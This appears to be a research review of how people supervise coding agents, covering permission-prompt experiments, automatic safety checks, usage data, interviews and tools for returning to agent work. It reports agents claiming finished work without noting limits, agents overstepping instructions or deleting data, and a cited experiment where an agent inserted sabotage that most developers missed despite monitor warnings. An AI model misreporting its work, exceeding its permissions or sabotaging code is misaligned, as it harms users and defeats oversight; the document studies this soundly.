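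The agents' own reports are little help in finding those errors. Artificial Analysis looked at 400 finished attempts that had lost points, including some by weaker models. In 349 of them (87%), the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Most of the points that leading models lost came from misreading the screen, and several of these models lost none through errors in clicking, typing or saving. A misread figure looks like any other figure in the finished spreadsheet, so a returning user would have to compare it with the original to find the mistake.

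## An experiment and usage records on permission prompts during a run

People can take as long as they like to check a finished spreadsheet, but they usually spend only a few seconds on a permission prompt. Suppose the agent asks to run "python3 setup.py" six minutes into the billing job, while the developer is halfway through fixing a different program. The developer has to leave that problem, decide about the command and then find their place again. This is a short but complete handoff, and the developer has very little information to base the decision on.

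The prompt shows the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine but allows the agent to run whatever code a script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems. The reports cover only cases where files were damaged, so they cannot show how often a prompt prevents damage.

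Prompts also look much the same whether they matter or not. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, summarises Anthropic's study of its own staff. One engineer compared the work to looking after small children, who make as much fuss over an unopened drink as over a cut finger. Interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer, which gives people a reason to answer quickly.

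### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people notice when a permission prompt is dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested the automatic check that replaces the user in auto mode on the same commands.

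The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check caught 937 (89%). The check caught 800 that the testers missed, the testers caught 6 that the check missed, and 137 were caught by both.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second line of defence, because they mostly caught commands that the check also caught. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring both the tester and the check to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

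These rates don't measure false alarms. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command but finished no work. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of Anthropic employees' work. The company has given no comparable rate for the testers.

### Testers with little to lose

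The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, which could have greatly affected what they approved. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of them answered questions about permissions. Of these, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who approved a destructive command may not have read it, or may have read it and correctly decided that nothing of value was at risk.

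The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the catch rate on real projects depends heavily on which is more common. If half of the 910 testers who approved the command had read it and would have refused it on their own machine, that rate would be 57%, not 13.6%. Testers also lacked an owner's knowledge of the project. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of last year's charges has a specific reason to stop at a command that deletes it.

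Other conditions should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and Anthropic doesn't describe any other work they had to return from when the prompt appeared. The experiment therefore measures how people judge prompts during a session, without the added effect of having been away.

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't say who chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the ones it had designed the check to block, the comparison would favour the check. The earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, while the later version missed 11% of the test commands. Some of those 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes stop dangerous actions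 in their own work. Anthropic also conceded that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real projects, using a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each. The comparison shows that some harmful actions get past people who have something to lose, but not what share of harmful actions do.

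### Fifty prompts later

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Declining alertness could explain only a small share of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept catching 17% throughout, the overall catch rate would have risen by only three or four percentage points.

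Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is also between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Randomizing when the dangerous prompt appears would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a slow tester might never reach a fiftieth prompt.

If the decline is real, people may have been tired, may have formed a habit of clicking "approve", or may have learned from 50 harmless prompts not to expect a harmful one, much as people searching for rare targets do. A break would help with tiredness but probably not with habit, while spacing the prompts out or making dangerous ones look different might help with habit. The experiment did not test any of these changes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This fits habit better than tiredness,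 because a night's sleep would relieve tiredness.

### People who expected a threat

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a repeat of the experiment. Two independent projects come close to repeating it, and people caught far more in both.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) is based on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed about a third of the threats on average, and 7% of players approved everything. They missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine.

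Wauters acknowledges that the game drew players from a technical news site, told them what to look for and made about a third of the commands dangerous. The results therefore don't show how people respond to real prompts. But they suggest that the testers' low score had less to do with understanding commands than with whether they were looking for danger, or thought it mattered. Players could also catch threats by refusing too many commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

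Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only 10 actions, because a model allowed the 8 routine ones. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

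| | Approve every action | Model allows routine actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The first group's 59.6% is not a failed replication of the 13.6%, because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, the descriptions were in plain language, and participants had just answered questions about similar actions. The actions were also not all harmful. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful, while only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

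The other two columns are more surprising, because fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already made them safe, though the study did not test this. Eighteen prompts are too few to create much of a habit, so cutting hundreds of prompts to dozens might still help.

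### What a 97% approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would also approve most prompts, and the rate alone doesn't show whether people read them. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 5 are dangerous, 25 are harmless but not what the user wants, and the rest are fine. A user who reads every prompt and refuses those 30 has a 97% approval rate. So does a user who reads none and refuses 30 at random, but that user will usually stop none of the dangerous ones.

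Automatic checks approve actions at similar rates. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, reports that its check blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and allows the rest. Boredom can't explain that rate in software, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention. To find out whether they have, a researcher needs to know which prompts people should have refused, which is why the planted command was useful despite its flaws.

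If users refuse 3% of all prompts, and testers late in a session refused only 5% of the clearly dangerous commands planted there, those testers were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from ordinary ones. This assumes that testers would have refused ordinary commands about as often as users do, which nobody has reported.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't accept whatever appears. They may read plans more closely because a plan describes the work in words and arrives near the start of the job, while the request is still fresh. But a plan is also more likely to need changing, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a better version, whereas there is little to discuss about a command to run the tests. The two rates therefore don't show that people are 13 times as attentive to plans, and for the same reason the 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention.

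People may not exercise much independent judgement when an agent asks them to choose between options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, even though that option was picked at random.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Most (77%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are hard to reconcile with the 86% of testers who approved a clearly dangerous command. Either people are less careful than they believe, or the testers behaved differently from people working on their own machines.

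### Approving everything in advance

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the experienced users had roughly 750 sessions behind them. They also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

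So experienced users approve fewer individual actions but step in more often. They may have sensibly switched to letting the agent work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Or some interruptions may replace refusals, because a user who has turned prompts off has no other way to object. People also interrupt to add a requirement or because they have changed their mind, so the 9% is not a rate of caught errors.

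The trend has other possible explanations. The product at the time asked about every action by default, and Anthropic notes that some of the rise may come from users changing that setting to suit a preference they already had. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were extremely broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent do almost anything by writing it as a Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

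Such rules should have removed many routine prompts and left people with more doubtful ones to judge. Yet the approval rate in Anthropic's figures rose from 93% in March to 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, but better models may also have proposed fewer bad actions, and the company may have counted prompts differently each time.

A person has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. If they have gone to do other work, automatic approval means the agent doesn't need them until it finishes or has a question. With an automatic check, they may still get an occasional prompt. In Cursor's version, about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. People may take these prompts more seriously because they are rare, but the results from Yan's participants give little reason to expect this.

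### Output doubled with no rise in the share of reverts

The company that told its developers to double their output showed little of the damage one would expect if people are approving so much without looking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that the average developer there went from 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

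People were checking less during this time. Human reviewers looked at 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that people were still catching the errors. The automated reviewers may have caught them, or the agents may have made fewer.

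A revert also requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. A developer who repaired the billing function by adding a line to subtract refunds would be making a bug fix, not a revert. In the study, heavier use of AI was associated with an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. It is unclear from the study whether the additional fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time to fix.

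Reverts can fall as a share of all changes even as their number rises. By the study's estimates, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number. A developer who used to make 100 changes, 5 of them reverts, would now make 180, 7 of them reverts. The share falls from 5% to 3.9%, but there are two more failures to deal with. According to the study, reverts also don't capture service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain.

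Public projects also show less human review, though not uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, but among people the paper classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. These counts leave out any careful reading developers do before submitting an agent's work, but include approvals from colleagues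 who haven't read it.

None of these records of finished code would capture the mistakes that permission prompts are meant to prevent. If an agent deletes a database while working on the billing function, the function may still be good, and nobody would have a reason to revert it.

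## Interviews with people who run agents, and trials of tools that help them return

Usage records show how often people approve an agent's actions, but not what they were doing while it worked or how much they had forgotten when they came back. Researchers have begun to interview people about this and to test tools that might help them return to the work.

### Waits of unknown length

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company about their most recent waits. The users found it very hard to predict how long a wait would last. One said the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Someone who doesn't know which to expect can't tell whether to keep watching or start other work.

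Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like wasted time, because the trace was hard to follow. Eleven also switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, and they often stayed away longer than they intended. One user regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

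People who leave also have to keep checking whether the agent has finished, stalled or asked something. Pu and colleagues describe this as monitoring two things at once, whereas most interruption research assumes a clean switch between tasks. In the memory-for-goals model, each thought about a task strengthens the memory of it, so these checks might help a little, though a person can wonder whether the billing agent has finished without thinking about the refunds themselves.

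An accurate countdown would make it easier to decide whether to leave. The researchers tried to predict the length of each wait from the start of the run with a language model, but it tended to overestimate and was too inaccurate to use.

Waiting for agents also makes it hard to measure how long work takes. METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which 57 open-source developers recorded the time they spent on tasks with and without AI. Some found this difficult with agents because they often did unrelated work while waiting. If a developer spends 5 minutes writing a request, leaves the agent running for 20 and spends 5 minutes checking the result, the task took 10 minutes or 30, depending on whether the wait counts. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. A survey that asked people how long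 they had been away from a task would have the same problem.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and relied on checking the result afterwards. The researchers suspect that the developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

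The two groups were small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the difference may only reflect who took part. The questions may also have contributed, because Pu and colleagues asked about particular recent waits, which could remind people of glances they would leave out when describing how they supervise in general.

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers for about 40 minutes each as they worked on their own projects with their usual agents, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers compared the diagrams with an older framework by Thomas Sheridan, in which the supervisor of a machine such as an autopilot plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns.

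The developers' diagrams needed a separate stage for waiting, during which they turned to another agent or to something unrelated. One developer said they sometimes just watched YouTube. The developers also treated review as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan's supervisor judges the work while monitoring it. One developer explained that the agent fills gaps in the plan by guessing, and that these guesses become visible only at review. The decision to skip refunds in the billing example is one such guess.

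Developers could also switch between watching and waiting during a single run, so an experiment that only compares people who stay with people who leave would miss a common way of working. The 40-minute sessions probably also understate how far people wander, because participants were talking aloud while a researcher watched.

### Questions that nobody answers

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often three. All found it an effort to coordinate and monitor the agents. One participant had forgotten what they told the first agent by the time they returned to its window. Others came back to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

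People usually stepped in because the agent had finished, asked a question, reported an error or taken unusually long. They most often missed the questions and errors, which needed the fastest response.

The billing agent would give only the first of these signals, so a developer who noticed it every time would know when to return but would have no particular reason to look at refunds.

Seven of the 14 participants kept text files of decisions and results to avoid relying on memory. One read these files often and said, "I'm not looking at code". Such a file is a good cue for resuming work if it contains the developer's own requirements. But if the agent wrote the file, the agent may have recorded a misunderstanding as a settled decision.

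### Checking code that feels like someone else's

Developers who do look at the code may find it unfamiliar, even in their own project. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said it was like reading someone else's handwriting. Another wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, but had to spend quite a bit of time figuring out how the code worked.

After asking the agent for a correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. If the developer in the billing example asks for refunds to be subtracted, the new version may do that but also change how the function treats cancelled charges. Someone who reviews only the refund line would miss the new error.

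How carefully people checked code depended on what it was for, so a single figure for how carefully a person reviews would hide differences between tasks. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, partly because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### Errors that people cannot report

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five of 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each one was. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability). Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included getting around a security restriction, not consulting the user when necessary and misreporting what the agent had done.

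The correlation describes people's opinions of written scenarios, so it does not show that they miss serious failures more often. Some people may have rated a failure as more serious because it would be hard to notice.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it could happen. Experience may have made the failure less frightening, but people can report only failures they noticed, so those who had missed one would be in the other group. Only 1 of 14 people said an agent had exposed private information, and the survey cannot show whether this is rare or usually goes unnoticed.

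How often a problem comes up in interviews is also a poor guide to how often it happens, because people don't recall every failure unprompted. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked all 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 gave a specific example that fitted the researchers' definition, and the answers together covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. After reading the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each of the 23 kinds. Thirteen of 16 said an agent had been too positive towards them, though nobody had mentioned this unprompted.

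Self-report is least reliable for defects people don't notice. Suppose two developers each receive ten faulty functions from an agent, and one catches eight while the other catches two. If an interviewer asks how many errors they have seen, they will truthfully answer eight and two. The second developer will seem to have the better agent, despite having accepted eight faulty functions.

### Waiting for a natural break

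One way to help people who miss an agent's question is to deliver it at a better moment. They might want a louder notification, but that would also interrupt whatever else they are doing. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey studied interruptions at different points within a task. Iqbal and Bailey (2007) developed models that detect natural breaks and distinguish between kinds of break. According to Pu and colleagues' summary of research on such breaks, interruptions are least disruptive there.

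Suppose the billing agent finishes while the developer is halfway through fixing another program. Software that recognises natural breaks could hold the agent's message until the developer saves the file or finishes the whole repair. The problem-state account of memory also predicts that waiting would help. The delay does little harm if the agent has finished. If it has stopped to ask a question, it does nothing until the developer answers, so an urgent question may be worth an interruption.

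The trials of Sidecar and ParallelPilot, two tools for people who work with agents, did not test this idea. Sidecar holds back new suggestions while the user is typing to the agent, but the researchers did not compare this with showing them immediately. ParallelPilot makes an agent's card blink when the agent needs an answer, whatever the developer is doing.

Even if better timing works with agents, it would mainly benefit the work that the message interrupts. Developers might also review the agent's code more carefully when they aren't thinking about something else, but an experiment would have to test that separately. A well-timed message still wouldn't remind them of the refund rule unless it included the original request.

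### Sidecar, a panel for use during the wait

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar to give people something useful to do without leaving the task. Sidecar is a panel beside the agent's chat, in the same browser tab. In it, a second language model reads the conversation, the trace and the files as the agent produces them. The model lists decisions that the user's request left open and suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask it questions or draft the next instruction, but it can't change the agent's work.

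In the billing example, Sidecar might list "treats refunded charges like cancelled ones" a few minutes after the developer wrote the request, while they still remember the rule. The second model picks out the decisions, so the agent doesn't have to identify its own choice as questionable. That model could still miss this decision or show others instead.

Sixteen people tried Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web applications, and everyone did one task with the panel and one without. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

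| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

The share of waiting time people spent on other tabs fell from 35% to 13%. A typical wait lasted only about 75 seconds, so this was a drop from about 26 seconds to 10. The logs don't record whether someone on the right tab was paying attention, and one participant stayed on the agent's page but picked up a phone.

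Six people noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One said that in the condition without the panel, they understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished interface. This is promising, but Pu and colleagues did not count how many unwanted decisions the agents made or how many people noticed without Sidecar, so they could not calculate the rate at which people caught errors. They also kept the tasks vague on purpose, which gave the agents more decisions to make than detailed requests would have.

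The higher mental demand came partly from participants thinking more about their own task. They welcomed this, and catching errors does take thought. But they also spent effort working out how the suggestions related to the agent's work, and some suggestions came too quickly or looked too far ahead. A designer without a coding background saw no use for decisions about an algorithm and wanted to know about spacing and fonts. Someone with that attitude might also ignore a technical-sounding line about refunds. Many participants said they looked at the panel more than at the agent's code, so the panel could draw attention away from errors it doesn't list.

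Sidecar mainly gets users to step away less, but few people would stay at the panel for a twenty-minute run. It also removes suggestions that go out of date before the user acts on them. A version for people who leave would need to keep showing important decisions until the user returns.

### ParallelPilot, a dashboard for several agents

ParallelPilot, by contrast, helps people keep up with agents they aren't watching. A planner works out which tasks can run at the same time and which would interfere with each other, for example by changing the same file. A logger keeps a full record of each run, a medium-length account and a one-line summary. A dashboard shows which agents are working, which have finished and which need an answer.

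Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running several agents. Each had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six tasks in another project with an ordinary coding assistant. The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary assistant | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
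| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Switching between agents disrupted focus | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Felt in control | 3.9 | 4.3 (no significant change) |
| Succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.9 | 4.1 (no significant change) |

Participants completed tasks 63% faster and found it easier to recover context. But they had little time to forget anything in 20 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that longer sessions might make recovery harder. Participants rated the logs, which hold most of the context, as less useful than the planner or the dashboard.

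The 63% is based on tasks reported as complete, whether or not the work was correct. The researchers checked that each of these tasks had a matching change in the code, but they did not require participants to review the code systematically, and they did not measure how accurately participants judged it. A billing function that ignored refunds might have counted as complete. As with fan-out, people can raise this measure by checking less, and the study doesn't show whether they did.

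Long and colleagues asked the 16 participants which condition made it easier to verify the agents' work. Nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary assistant. The researchers point out that knowing when to step in differs from knowing what to do. A notice that an agent is stuck shows the developer where to go, but to judge working code they need to look at it and remember what it should do.

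With only 16 participants, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in control. But some of their comments suggest why helping people track agents might not improve control. Two said that switching between agents in their usual setup made them reconstruct what each one was doing and so reinforced their memory, as the memory-for-goals model predicts. ParallelPilot spared participants some of this work, and another described "giving up my internal representation" of the project. A dashboard could make it easier to find the right agent while leaving people less able to judge what it has done. This is worth testing, but two or three people's impressions can't establish it.

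Developers may accept malicious code even after a direct warning. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% still accepted malicious code and said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. ParallelPilot's four signals are much less specific than those warnings, and none indicates that finished code looks wrong.

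### Notes that one agent leaves for another

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested how much written context helps whoever takes over a job, using agents instead of people. They had one agent start on 75 software problems and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first code edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. They then gave the 181 unfinished jobs to a second agent.

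The second agent always received the original request and the current files. In one condition it received nothing else, and in the others it also received the first agent's full trace, a free-form summary or structured notes. The structured notes, like I-PASS, had fixed headings, which included what had changed, what the tests showed and what was still uncertain. In the table, a step is any action the second agent took or any result it got back. The three figures in each cell are for Qwen, Gemma and Devstral as the second agent's model.

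| Context beyond the files | Median steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 / 49 / 175 | 46.4% / 42.5% / 34.3% |
| Full trace | 41 / 21 / 73 | 52.5% / 49.2% / 49.2% |
| Summary | 53 / 33 / 123 | 51.4% / 44.2% / 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 / 39 / 125 | 50.8% / 43.6% / 44.8% |

Context about the first agent's work reduced the median number of steps by 20% to 59%. Without it, the second agent had to work out what the first had tried and why, often by repeating tests. Some savings were smaller when the researchers compared runs that started from the same half-finished job. For Gemma with structured notes, the plausible range for the saving was only 1% to 18%.

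The effect on success was less consistent. With the full trace, the share of problems solved rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. With summaries and structured notes it rose by 1 to 11 points, and this increase was statistically significant only for Devstral. The overall rates also include jobs that the first agent had already solved, where the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. On the 110 jobs that still needed work, the three models solved 14% to 24% with the files alone, and 24% to 28% with the kind of context that worked best for each.

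People may not benefit in the same way as agents, partly because they read much more slowly. The full trace typically added about 80,000 characters to the second agent's first prompt. A person would need nearly an hour to read that, at six characters a word and 238 words a minute, which Long and colleagues cite as the average speed for reading non-fiction. The notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, which would take about two minutes to read. People may therefore prefer the notes even though the agents often did better with the trace.

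The second agent also differed from a returning developer in having the complete request and no memory of the job. A developer remembers part of the job and may not reread the request. The researchers told the agent to treat the notes as evidence to check. Few coding tools tell their users to do this, and people might not do it if told.

The second agent's task also differed from a review because it had to continue unfinished work, whereas a developer often has to decide whether to accept work that the first agent has reported as finished. The researchers scored the final code with hidden tests and did not count how often the second agent detected a mistake in the work it inherited.

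Saving steps helps only if the steps were unnecessary. A developer who reads "refunds handled, all tests pass" can accept the code in one step, but would skip the one check that could expose the error. Agents may have a similar weakness. On unfinished problems, Gemma did slightly worse with notes than with the files alone. KC and Budathoki warn that notes can do harm if they leave out important evidence or if the second agent trusts the first one's interpretation too much.

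### A study that would score the return

The planned study by Hapuarachchi and Edwards comes closer to the billing example because people will leave their work and return after it has changed. The researchers separate three problems that tools often treat as one: keeping the agent running, finding its work again, and remembering what the work was for and what should happen next. Existing software solves the first problem. Their software, Omo, gives each project a virtual room, which should help people find the work and may help them remember its purpose and next steps.

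In one example, someone asks an agent to preserve line breaks in both the preview and the printed version of a worksheet. The agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. When the person returns, they can easily find the project and see that the preview works, but they will notice the error only if they remember that they also asked about the printed version.

The study will compare an Omo room to a list of clearly named sessions and to a fixed two-dimensional layout. All three will give access to the same code, instructions and changes. Participants will include people who aren't professional developers. The study includes the two-dimensional layout because an earlier experiment found that people preferred three-dimensional displays but did not work faster with them.

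A participant in the billing example would have to state the goal (refunds reduce the total), the change (the agent's code skips refunds) and a suitable next instruction (subtract them) to make a correct return. If the researchers report the three parts separately, they could tell someone who has forgotten the goal from someone who remembers it but has not understood the change. They will also record unsafe instructions separately, so a quick but dangerous answer can't count as a success.

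A virtual room may not help. The researchers cite experiments in which walking through a doorway into another room made people forget things, and in one of these, going back to the first room did not help them remember. Their only evidence so far that Omo works is their own experience. They also found that it could display "working" after an agent had finished.

The study's main purpose is to compare interfaces, not to measure the effect of absence. If everyone returns first after the short break and then the next day, practice from the first return could hide some of what they forgot overnight. They may also learn to expect trouble, because every return will involve something that needs their attention.

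The trials of Sidecar and ParallelPilot also don't establish the effect of absence, because neither trial varied how long people were away or counted the errors they caught. An experiment could measure this effect by randomly assigning people to return after, say, one minute, twenty minutes or a day. Everyone should return to the same finished work, so that a longer absence doesn't also mean more changes to review. Some of the work should contain planted errors and some should be correct, so that people can't score well by rejecting everything. Only half of the participants would see their original request when they returned. If a longer absence reduced accuracy only among those who didn't see the request, forgotten requirements would be the likely cause, and showing the request again would be a simple remedy.
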